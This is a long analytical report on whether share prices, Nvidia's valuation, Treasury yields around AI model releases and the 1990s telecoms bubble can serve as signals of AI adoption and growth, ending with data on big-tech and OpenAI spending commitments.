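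The study uses AI consumption to predict share returns, but an analyst who wants to forecast adoption needs evidence that today's returns predict next quarter's consumption. The result may even be evidence against using share prices as an early signal. Borri and colleagues suggest that investors may have been revising their expectations during the sample about which companies AI would help. If so, prices lagged AI's spread. Their other explanation is that high-beta shares are risky and investors demand extra return for holding them, in which case that extra return doesn't forecast adoption.

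### An event study of agent announcements

An event study compares share price moves around news with a known date to the moves that the shares' usual behaviour would predict. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applies this method to the IT-services part of the sell-off. The sample has eight companies, including IBM and Accenture, that maintain or modernise old software; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that probably depend on such software; and seven large software companies as a benchmark.

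Gong measured returns relative to the benchmark from the day before each event to the day after:

| Event in 2026 | Companies that service old software | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January, Anthropic announcement about IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February, market reaction to the COBOL news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March, Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

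The February result is consistent with investors marking down the companies that sell the work AI might do. It is harder to explain why bank shares also fell, since cheaper modernisation should help banks, as Gong expected it might. If share prices were good forecasts of the gains from adoption, shares in the likely adopters should have risen.

Gong presents the study as exploratory, and it has several weaknesses. The timing is a problem because the service companies fell only 0.9% in a window that starts on 24 February, so almost all of the 6.4% fall came on 23 February, the day of the news coverage. Gong also chose the February event for the main regression partly because it separated the groups most clearly, which makes a strong result more likely. Even so, the extra fall for service companies was only borderline significant (2.6 points, with a *t*-statistic of −1.95), and how often a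 company's filings mentioned old software did not reliably predict its fall.

Another problem is that the benchmark includes Salesforce and Intuit, which were caught up in the same sell-off. On 24 February Anthropic announced integrations with both companies, and software shares rose. A rise in the benchmark makes other companies' returns look worse by comparison, so part of the measured fall may reflect a rise in Salesforce's shares.

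### The AI revenue implied by Nvidia's value

One can also work backwards from a share price to a rough forecast. Todd (May 2024), in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, estimated how much AI revenue would justify Nvidia's value and concluded that the market for AI chips had to grow to about $200 billion a year by 2027.

Todd's first step can be approximated with round numbers. Nvidia was worth $1,910 billion on 22 February 2024 (Tully, 2024, *Nvidia investors are on top of the world*). The approximation assumes that a mature company is worth 20 times its yearly profit and that Nvidia keeps half its revenue as profit. The remaining steps use Todd's own figures.

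| Step | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's profit | 1,910 ÷ 20 | 96 |
| Nvidia's sales | 96 ÷ 0.5 | 191, or roughly 200 |
| Chips plus other hardware and electricity | 200 × 1.8 | 360 |
| Adding AI companies' labour costs | 360 × 1.4 | 504 |
| AI revenue needed for normal profits | Todd's estimate | 800 |

So AI companies would need about $500 billion a year to break even. The "trillions" in Todd's title refer to the most customers would be willing to pay for the services, which he assumes is several times what they actually pay.

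Grayden, a commenter on the post, argued that Todd's figures were consistent with Nvidia's value but not implied by it. The first two rows show that if Nvidia's profit margin fell to 25%, the same share price would require sales of $382 billion. Another commenter, Wayne Chang, pointed out that the price doesn't determine the date either, since investors might expect $180 billion of sales in 2027 or in 2035. Todd accepted that other scenarios were possible, but replied that Nvidia's margin was already very high and more likely to fall, which would increase the required sales.

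The answer also changes with the share price. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia was briefly worth $3,340 billion that June, which by the same arithmetic implies sales of $334 billion. That is 75% more than the figure from four months earlier, though AI's prospects had hardly improved that much.

Nvidia's sales have easily passed Todd's figure. They were $60.9 billion in the year to January 2024, according to WisdomTree (2024). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* (2026) reports that in May 2026 analysts expected $391 billion for the year to January 2027, an increase of 81%. Their estimate has since risen to $411 billion. The 81% increase implies sales of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, so Nvidia reached Todd's level a year or more early.

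AI revenue is much further behind. The two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. Comparing this with Todd's break-even figure requires spreading the cost of chips over their working lives, which he puts at about four years in one example. Nvidia's sales over the four years to January 2027 should total between $750 billion and $900 billion, or roughly $190–225 billion for each year of use. With Todd's allowances for other costs, the industry would need revenue of about $470–570 billion a year to break even, around five times what the two laboratories take in.

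This comparison makes the shortfall look larger than it is. Nvidia also sells chips for games and other uses. Google and Meta use GPUs to improve search and advertising, and the resulting income doesn't appear as AI revenue. Many of the newest chips are not yet in service. But the calculation also leaves out chips from Nvidia's competitors, whose cost AI revenue also has to cover. Todd wrote in reply to a reader that chip spending would probably run a couple of years ahead of revenue. His deadline for the $500 billion is the end of 2027, so the forecast has not failed, but if the two laboratories were the only sellers, their revenue would have to grow nearly fivefold in about a year to meet it.

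### Did shares lead adoption?

Nvidia's share price rose ahead of its sales. In early 2024 the price made sense only if sales roughly tripled, and they did within two years. But chip sales measure what companies invest in AI, which can far exceed what customers use or pay for, as the gap in revenue shows.

The software sell-off is weaker evidence that share prices anticipate adoption. It did come just before a surge in use. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter grew almost eightfold between January and July 2026, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. However, OpenRouter's traffic had already grown 14-fold in the year before the sell-off, while shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX were sliding, so investors may have been reacting to a trend that was well under way.

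The recovery is harder to reconcile with a forecast of adoption. If falling software shares meant that businesses were about to use more AI, rising shares from April to October should have meant they were about to use less, but Anthropic's revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter. Investors had instead changed their minds about whether software companies could profit from AI, and by December they had changed them again about Salesforce.

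## Treasury yields around AI model releases

Halperin's preferred gauge of AI is the interest rate on US government bonds, or Treasuries. According to the theory linking this rate to AI, long-term rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

### Why growth and extinction would both raise rates

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from people's reasons for saving. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be dead in twenty years, or to be so much richer that an extra dollar will matter less to them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

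In a standard model with one representative saver, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2 + \delta$$

Here $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is the expected yearly growth of consumption, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that growth and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction. Risk aversion, $\gamma$, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

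In their simplest calculation, Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and risk aversion at 1, and leave out uncertainty and extinction. If growth per person is 1% a year, the real interest rate is then 2%. They define "aligned transformative AI" as technology that raises growth above 30% a year. At 30% growth, the real rate would be 31%. Including a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate.

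Uncertainty lowers rates, sometimes by a lot, because people save more as a precaution against bad outcomes. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that current investment in AI implies expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, but the risk-free rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point. A small rise in rates could therefore accompany a large rise in expected growth.

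Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and rates on past data. They used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, such as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), and forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries. When forecasters expected faster growth over ten years, ten-year real rates tended to be higher, and higher real rates were followed by faster growth. Several earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relationship but used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. Short-term rates can obscure the relationship because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them. None of these data include growth near 30%.

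The link also depends on extra money mattering less to people as they get richer, and Chow and colleagues describe two cases where this might not hold. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally leaves them just as keen to save. The same could happen if AI creates new goods worth saving for, such as a treatment that adds decades to life. In both cases explosive growth would leave rates unchanged, though the risk of extinction would still raise them.

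### How far a 30-year yield would rise

The possibility of explosive growth affects long-term yields less than one might expect. A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in 30 years is worth 100/1.02³⁰ = $55.21 today if the real rate stays at 2%. If investors were sure that growth would rise to 21% and push the real rate to 22% after ten years, the bond would be worth 100/(1.02¹⁰ × 1.22²⁰) = $1.54. If they are unsure which will happen, and we ignore any risk premium, the bond's price is the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities.

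| Chance of the jump | Price of the bond | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55.21 | 2.0% |
| 10% | $49.84 | 2.3% |
| 50% | $28.37 | 4.3% |
| 90% | $6.90 | 9.3% |
| 100% | $1.54 | 14.9% |

A 50% chance of explosive growth roughly halves the price of a 30-year bond. But the buyer earns that discount back over the life of the bond, so the annual yield rises by only 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance adds about a third of a point, which would be very hard to distinguish from everything else that moves yields.

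The 30-year yield is also a poor guide to when the jump will happen. It would be 4.3% with a 50% chance of a jump after ten years, and 3.8% with the same chance of a jump after 20 years. The 20-year yield would differ more between the two cases, at 4.8% with the earlier jump and 2.0% with the later one.

### Yields around 30 releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields move around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

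Outsiders sometimes see a model before its release. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week early. The main window therefore runs from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after. Andrews and Farboodi also report results for 15 days each way.

These windows overlap a great deal, especially in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates. To separate the effects of neighbouring releases, Andrews and Farboodi fit the regression

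$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-30}^{30} \alpha_j \mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change in a yield on day $t$, $\tau$ runs over the release dates and $\alpha_j$ is the typical change $j$ trading days from a release. If a day falls five days after one release and eight days before another, the regression treats the change in yield on that day as $\alpha_5 + \alpha_{-8}$ plus noise. Adding up the $\alpha$s gives the total change over the window.

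Treasury yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, possibly because of leaks.

Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to see whether chance could explain the pattern:

- The permutation test picks random trading dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. It assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random. This would be wrong if, say, one laboratory's launch prompts another's.
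- The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the real release dates and sliding the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes instead that yields behave in the same way throughout the period. It also has to leave out releases after 7 July 2025, so it is less likely to detect a real effect.

A release can be good or bad news about AI progress. To tell which, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on several knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases ("faster") and later around the other 13 ("slower").

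When testing many maturities and two kinds of bond, some results are likely to look significant by chance, so the table gives *p*-values that correct for this. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Releases | Test | 15 days each way | 30 days each way |
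|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 30 | Rank correlation with Metaculus | 0.003 | 0.441 |

After the correction, only one of the four results is significant for all 30 releases together. Three are significant for the faster releases, and none for the slower ones.

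A significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. The last row gives more direct evidence by comparing how the releases rank by change in yield with how they rank by change in the Metaculus forecast. The two rankings agree fairly well in the shorter window (the correlation is 0.61 for ten-year TIPS) but not in the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller *p*-value in each row to account for having two windows to choose from. This gives permutation *p*-values of 0.014 for the faster releases and 0.078 for all 30, and a *p*-value of 0.006 for the rank correlation.

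The pattern does not depend on any single date. The results are similar without 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, even though Silicon Valley Bank's collapse four days earlier may also have affected yields. The declines do lose statistical significance when certain sets of two or three dates are left out. At long maturities, the declines are unusually large compared with those around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, big technology conferences and Treasury auctions. Overall, this is fairly good evidence, for a sample of 17, that yields fall around impressive releases.

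### Were investors disappointed?

If the theory is right, falling yields mean investors came to expect less growth or a lower chance of extinction. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the paper, interpreted them this way. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with "No". In September 2026 Halperin told Roytburg that the declines "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed".

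The Metaculus results make disappointment a less convincing explanation. If yields fell because investors lowered their expectations for AI, they should have fallen most after releases that made progress look slower. Instead, they fell around releases that made it look faster. Investors might have expected even more than the Metaculus forecasters did and been disappointed by models that impressed the forecasters, but this would have had to happen repeatedly.

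The size of the declines is another problem for this explanation. Using a simple version of the theory with risk aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases this comes to 1.47 points, most of the growth that a rich country normally expects. If the cause was a lower chance of extinction, or of an AI paradise in which money no longer matters, the annual chance would have had to fall by a total of 2.93 percentage points. It must then have started at 2.93% or more, which amounts to at least a 59% chance within 30 years, and few bond investors can have believed that.

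At long maturities, ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones (TIPS), which also suggests that a change in the perceived chance of extinction was not the only cause. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after an extinction, so if investors came to think extinction less likely, both prices should rise by the same proportion. Ordinary bonds may have gained more because investors also came to expect lower inflation.

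Any explanation based on AI news has to account for why yields didn't rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases and 1.3 around the faster ones. But almost all of this difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% from late 2023 and had little room to rise.

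### Why good AI news might lower yields

Yields can fall even as AI speeds up economic growth, because the people who gain from AI may not be the people whose saving determines the yield on safe bonds. The simple theory leaves this out by treating the whole economy as one saver. Suppose AI makes shareholders much richer but threatens the wages of people who keep their savings in bonds. Those people will want to save more, which can push yields down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate drops to near zero.

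A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found the opposite. In its model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI is invented, and interest rates rise substantially before then. The direction in which rates move therefore depends on who the modeller assumes will benefit.

Higher saving by the rich could also lower yields without anybody becoming poorer. Rich households save a larger share of their income, so if AI mainly raises their wealth, they will have more to invest and will put some of it into safe bonds.

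Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron explain the declines through the government's budget instead. According to The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. When growth is faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, which makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield on it.

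The three economists estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, now about $32 trillion. They estimate that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully took this into account, though elsewhere their essay gives 1.01 points for the same scenario. In the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, ten-year yields fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the 17 releases. If the 0.7-point estimate is right, each release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.01 points to explain this fall, which is much more plausible than the large losses of growth that the simple theory requires.

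The budget explanation has weaknesses. If investors came to see US debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

The safer-debt explanation would also work only for modest growth. Safer debt can remove the part of the yield that compensates investors for risk, but that part is at most a few percentage points, too little to offset a 29-point rise in the real rate. The wealth explanation is more damaging to Halperin's argument because it can account for low rates even when growth is very fast.

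### Open-weight releases

Almost all the models in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning the developer kept the weights private. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. He compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 days after.

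| | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield, percentage points | −0.13 to −0.18 | +0.11 to +0.15 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| 30-year TIPS yield, percentage points | −0.07 to −0.10 | +0.07 to +0.09 | 0.15 to 0.18 |

The average effect across both kinds of release is close to zero, which resolves an oddity in the original finding. Taken at face value, the declines around releases in 2023 and 2024 implied that yields, which averaged about 4.25%, would otherwise have been 1.5 points higher.

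Open-weight models also tend to be less capable than closed ones, and many are Chinese. Björkegren checked whether these differences could explain the contrast. He found no consistent effect of a model's performance, its distance from the frontier or, among open models, whether a Chinese laboratory had made it. The rise in yields around open releases is his least certain result, since in some tests he could not distinguish it from the general trend.

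He also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, whereas Andrews and Farboodi did find one. The two studies cover different models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

The budget explanation doesn't fit the contrast between open and closed releases well, because a good open-weight model should also help growth and so improve the government's finances. An explanation based on who benefits fits better. If anyone can run a model, the gains may go to many companies and their customers instead of a few laboratories and their shareholders, so fewer people have to fear being left behind. Björkegren suggests another possibility, that open models encourage a wider range of companies to invest,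 and that these companies have to borrow more than the technology giants do. He doesn't claim to know which explanation is right, and the release dates might coincide with other market news.

### What the level of rates can rule out

Halperin bases his argument about timelines on the level of real rates. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a percentage point to real rates, so rates should be far higher if investors firmly expected 30% growth within 20 or 30 years. He concludes that investors don't expect such growth with much confidence.

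In the bond example above, a 30-year yield of 2.75% corresponds to a 20% chance of the jump after ten years if the real rate would be 2% without AI, and a 41% chance if it would be 1%. Investors clearly weren't treating explosive growth as almost certain, but the yield is compatible with a one-in-five chance of it within ten years, and someone who believes that already has short timelines.

Nobody can observe what the underlying rate would be without AI, and economists disagree about what determines it. For example, Stephen Miran argued as a Federal Reserve governor that policies such as higher tariffs were pushing the rate down strongly (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026).

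Halperin himself says that growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates. In the bond example, a 50% chance that the real rate rises from 2% to 5% after ten years would bring the 30-year yield to only 2.8%.

Even a perfect forecast of growth would be weak evidence of when AI will reach human ability, because capable AI might not cause explosive growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. An investor could expect such AI by 2030 and still see no reason to sell bonds. Real rates are therefore better evidence of how much AI will change the economy than of its capability.

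### Could the bond market be wrong?

In the 2023 blog post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low real interest rates mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or that financial markets are radically underestimating how soon it will come. They relied on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know, because anyone who knows better can make money by trading until the price is right.

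One objection is that very few bond traders have a view on transformative AI. Halperin told Roytburg that in a survey he helped run, most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth. Believers in explosive growth are investing tens of billions of dollars in AI, but that is tiny compared with the bond market's $32 trillion of debt. If yields do respond to model releases, however, some bond traders must be paying attention to AI, and they may think good news about it is good for bonds.

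A more serious objection is that even a trader who is sure of explosive growth would find it hard to profit from that growth in the bond market. The obvious trade is to borrow long-term bonds, sell them and buy them back after their price falls. Suppose a trader did this on 5 October 2026, when the 30-year Treasury yield reached its high for the year of 5.66%. By 25 November the yield was down to 5.23%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). A bond with a single payment in 30 years would have gained about 13%, so the trader would have lost that much in seven weeks. In the same period, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which had a record score on Epoch AI's index.

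The trader might have to bear such losses for a decade before being proved right, and a fund manager's clients would probably withdraw their money long before then. The profit is also less attractive because it would arrive when nearly everyone is rich in the boom scenario, or when nobody is alive to collect it in the extinction scenario. Someone who expects either scenario could instead take out a large fixed-rate mortgage and spend the money now, as the theory predicts, but millions of households would have to do this to move the Treasury market.

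These objections explain how the market could underestimate AI for years, but they don't show that it does. Halperin's argument is still reasonable evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or two, though it is weaker evidence that such growth won't happen.

### Deficits, inflation and AI borrowing

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. The theory predicts a rise, but Halperin thinks that the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation probably explains most of this one and that spending on data centres explains some.

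Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with the government for investors' money, which can raise yields whether or not the investment pays off. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported in June that technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt that year. Analysts thought this borrowing, along with fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve, had helped push 30-year yields in May to their highest level since 2007. In August, Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) attributed a decade high in inflation-adjusted borrowing costs to bond sales by AI companies and governments.

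This borrowing may have a limited effect on Treasury yields. The effect is strongest when investors see a technology company's bonds as a close substitute for Treasuries. But MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that since AI borrowing accelerated in the autumn of 2025, investors have begun to demand higher yields relative to Treasuries from many of the big cloud companies, so their bonds have become less like Treasuries.

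Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI and most of the rest to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). ING thought most of AI's share came from higher growth expectations, not borrowing. Thirty-year yields rose by about one percentage point from their low in February to their peak in October, so a fifth of that would be about 0.2 points. By Halperin's rule of thumb, this would mean only about 0.2 points of extra growth a year.

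Yields have fallen around impressive releases, which is hard to reconcile with ING's view that AI is raising yields through growth expectations. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that AI may lower real rates in the medium term, by making people save more as a precaution and by improving the outlook for government finances, even if it eventually raises growth. Both views could be partly right, because borrowing to fund AI can push yields up over many months while each new model lowers them slightly. Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025, before the 2026 borrowing, so yields may no longer respond to new models in the same way.

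## The telecoms bubble and AI investment today

Borrowing to build data centres has a precedent in the telecoms boom of 1996 to 2002, when companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected the internet to grow very fast. The internet grew, but many investors in these companies lost most of their money. The boom is a useful test of what prices indicate when investors are right about a technology but wrong about its timing and profits.

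### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s, people in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. In a talk, *Internet traffic growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, quoted the head of the London Internet Exchange as saying it doubled "every hundred days". In a later summary for network engineers, Odlyzko linked the claim to the telecoms company WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, used a version of the claim in 2000 to persuade financial analysts that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand over the next few years.

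Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main US networks did double every three or four months for a short period in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled every year, by which he meant growth of between 70% and 150%.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. The main US networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had grown that much by the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. If traffic had instead grown at the fast rate for two years and then doubled yearly for four, it would have grown between 1,000-fold and 4,000-fold.

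Until 1995, the National Science Foundation, a public body, funded the main network and measured its traffic. The private companies that took over did not release their figures, though better data would have helped. According to the internet-measurement group CAIDA, the true growth rate took five years to emerge.

### More traffic and less revenue

Even yearly doubling is very fast, but capacity grew faster. Odlyzko gives the example of the link between the Swiss academic network SWITCH and the United States. Between May 1996 and February 2001, the link's traffic grew by 88% a year and its capacity by 165% a year. Traffic therefore rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths. Adding capacity did little to attract more traffic. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic jumped briefly and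 then returned to its usual growth rate.

Elsewhere, companies left a great deal of fibre "dark", carrying no traffic. The price of transatlantic capacity was falling rapidly by early 2001. If traffic doubles in a year and the price of carrying it falls by 60%, the carriers' revenue falls by 20%. A company that has borrowed heavily expecting 16-fold growth can't survive that for long. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002.

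### Reading the prices in 1999 and 2002

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. Someone who relied on share prices in 1999 would have concluded correctly that the internet would transform the economy, but would have expected it too soon. Odlyzko noted that new products still took about a decade to become widespread, although the web itself was a notable exception. The falling price of bandwidth would have been little help, because either weak demand or rapidly growing supply could have caused it.

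Odlyzko reported in a 2003 paper that internet traffic was still close to doubling every year. Doubling every year would have increased traffic more than fiftyfold between the end of 1996 and October 2002, when share prices and bandwidth prices both made the internet look like a disappointment. An analyst who checked one price against the other would have become more confident in that wrong conclusion, and only a count of the traffic would have corrected it.

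### A boom and bust with rational investors

Pástor and Veronesi show that a successful technology can produce a boom and bust in share prices even if all investors are rational, so the telecoms bubble may not have been entirely due to foolish investors.

In their model, adopting a new technology would change the economy's productivity by an unknown amount, which could be negative. A few small companies try it, and investors learn from the results. The rest of the economy switches only if the expected gain comes to outweigh the cost of switching and the remaining risk.

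At first, an investor who owns many different shares would lose little if the technology failed, so investors require little extra return for that risk. As large-scale adoption becomes more likely, everybody's wealth comes to depend on the technology. Diversification no longer removes the risk, so investors require a higher return, which pushes share prices down. Expected profits also rise, because adoption becomes likely only if the technology works well. Share prices therefore rise early on, when the growth in expected profits has the larger effect, and fall later, when the higher required return outweighs it.

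In a hypothetical example, investors require a return of 2% a year plus 6% times a company's beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the whole market. They expect the company to make the same payment every year forever.

| Stage | Expected yearly payment | Beta | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | $5.00 | 1 | 8% | $62.50 |
| Good results | $10.00 | 1 | 8% | $125.00 |
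| Adoption almost certain | $10.50 | 2 | 14% | $75.00 |

The share loses 40% of its value in the last stage, even though investors then expect higher payments than at any earlier stage. The Nasdaq's actual beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and 2002.

Investors in the model never expect the crash, because they don't know whether the economy will adopt the technology. The pattern looks predictable only to people who study the technologies that succeeded. In another example, American railway shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, compared with 34% for other shares, but the railway network more than tripled in length during the 1850s.

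If the model is right, a crash in technology shares can be a sign that large-scale adoption has arrived. Pástor and Veronesi date large-scale adoption of the internet to 2002, just before US productivity growth rose from about 1% a year to 2.5%. However, they infer that date partly from the share prices, so the date is not independent evidence that the crash signalled adoption.

The model also leaves out the false claims about traffic, which Odlyzko believes helped to inflate the bubble. The two explanations are compatible. A rational investor could have overpaid for Level 3 because the companies with accurate traffic data kept it private.

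### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes $1.3 trillion of future lease payments, some of them spread over 30 years, and some spending unrelated to data centres. It is therefore a poor guide to what the companies will spend in any one year.

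Odlyzko criticised a similar mismatch in 2001, when companies were still selling capacity on undersea cables in 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a buyer would need almost ten times as much capacity within three years, and the original link might then not be worth keeping. A data-centre lease is less risky because the tenant can replace the chips, though newer chips may need more power and cooling than the building can provide.

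*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion in capital spending for 2026. All except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which means they invested more than their operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta make large profits from advertising, so they could keep this up for much longer than most telecoms companies could. But they now have to fund part of their investment from savings or outside investors.

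Some companies also get money from their own suppliers and customers. Oracle plans to reduce its initial outlay through supplier financing and customer prepayments, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). With supplier financing, a server maker might in effect lend to Oracle by delivering machines now and accepting payment later. The server maker can then report a sale before anyone has paid to use AI on those machines. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent computing power to AI laboratories they have invested in, so part of an investment can come back as cloud revenue.

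### Three indicators with one source

Suppose an AI laboratory receives $5 billion a year from customers and $10 billion from investors. It spends $12 billion renting GPUs, which pushes up rents. The GPUs' owners order more, so the wait for new chips gets longer. The chipmaker's expected profits rise, and so does its share price. An analyst now has three signs of strong demand for AI, but investors supplied two-thirds of the laboratory's money. If they refuse to invest the following year, the laboratory can spend only $5 billion, and all three indicators are likely to fall.

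Agreement between indicators is much weaker evidence when they have a common cause. If each of three indicators had a 30% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, all three would be misleading only 2.7% of the time. If the same investors' money drives all of them, the chance could be close to 30%.

In the real market, this problem mostly concerns OpenAI. Its revenue covered less than half of its spending in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's covered nearly all of its operating costs. Anthropic may depend more on investors from now on, since its stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

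*오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at the current rate but less if spending rises to meet the commitments. Investors have also become more cautious. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is reportedly struggling to raise even that.

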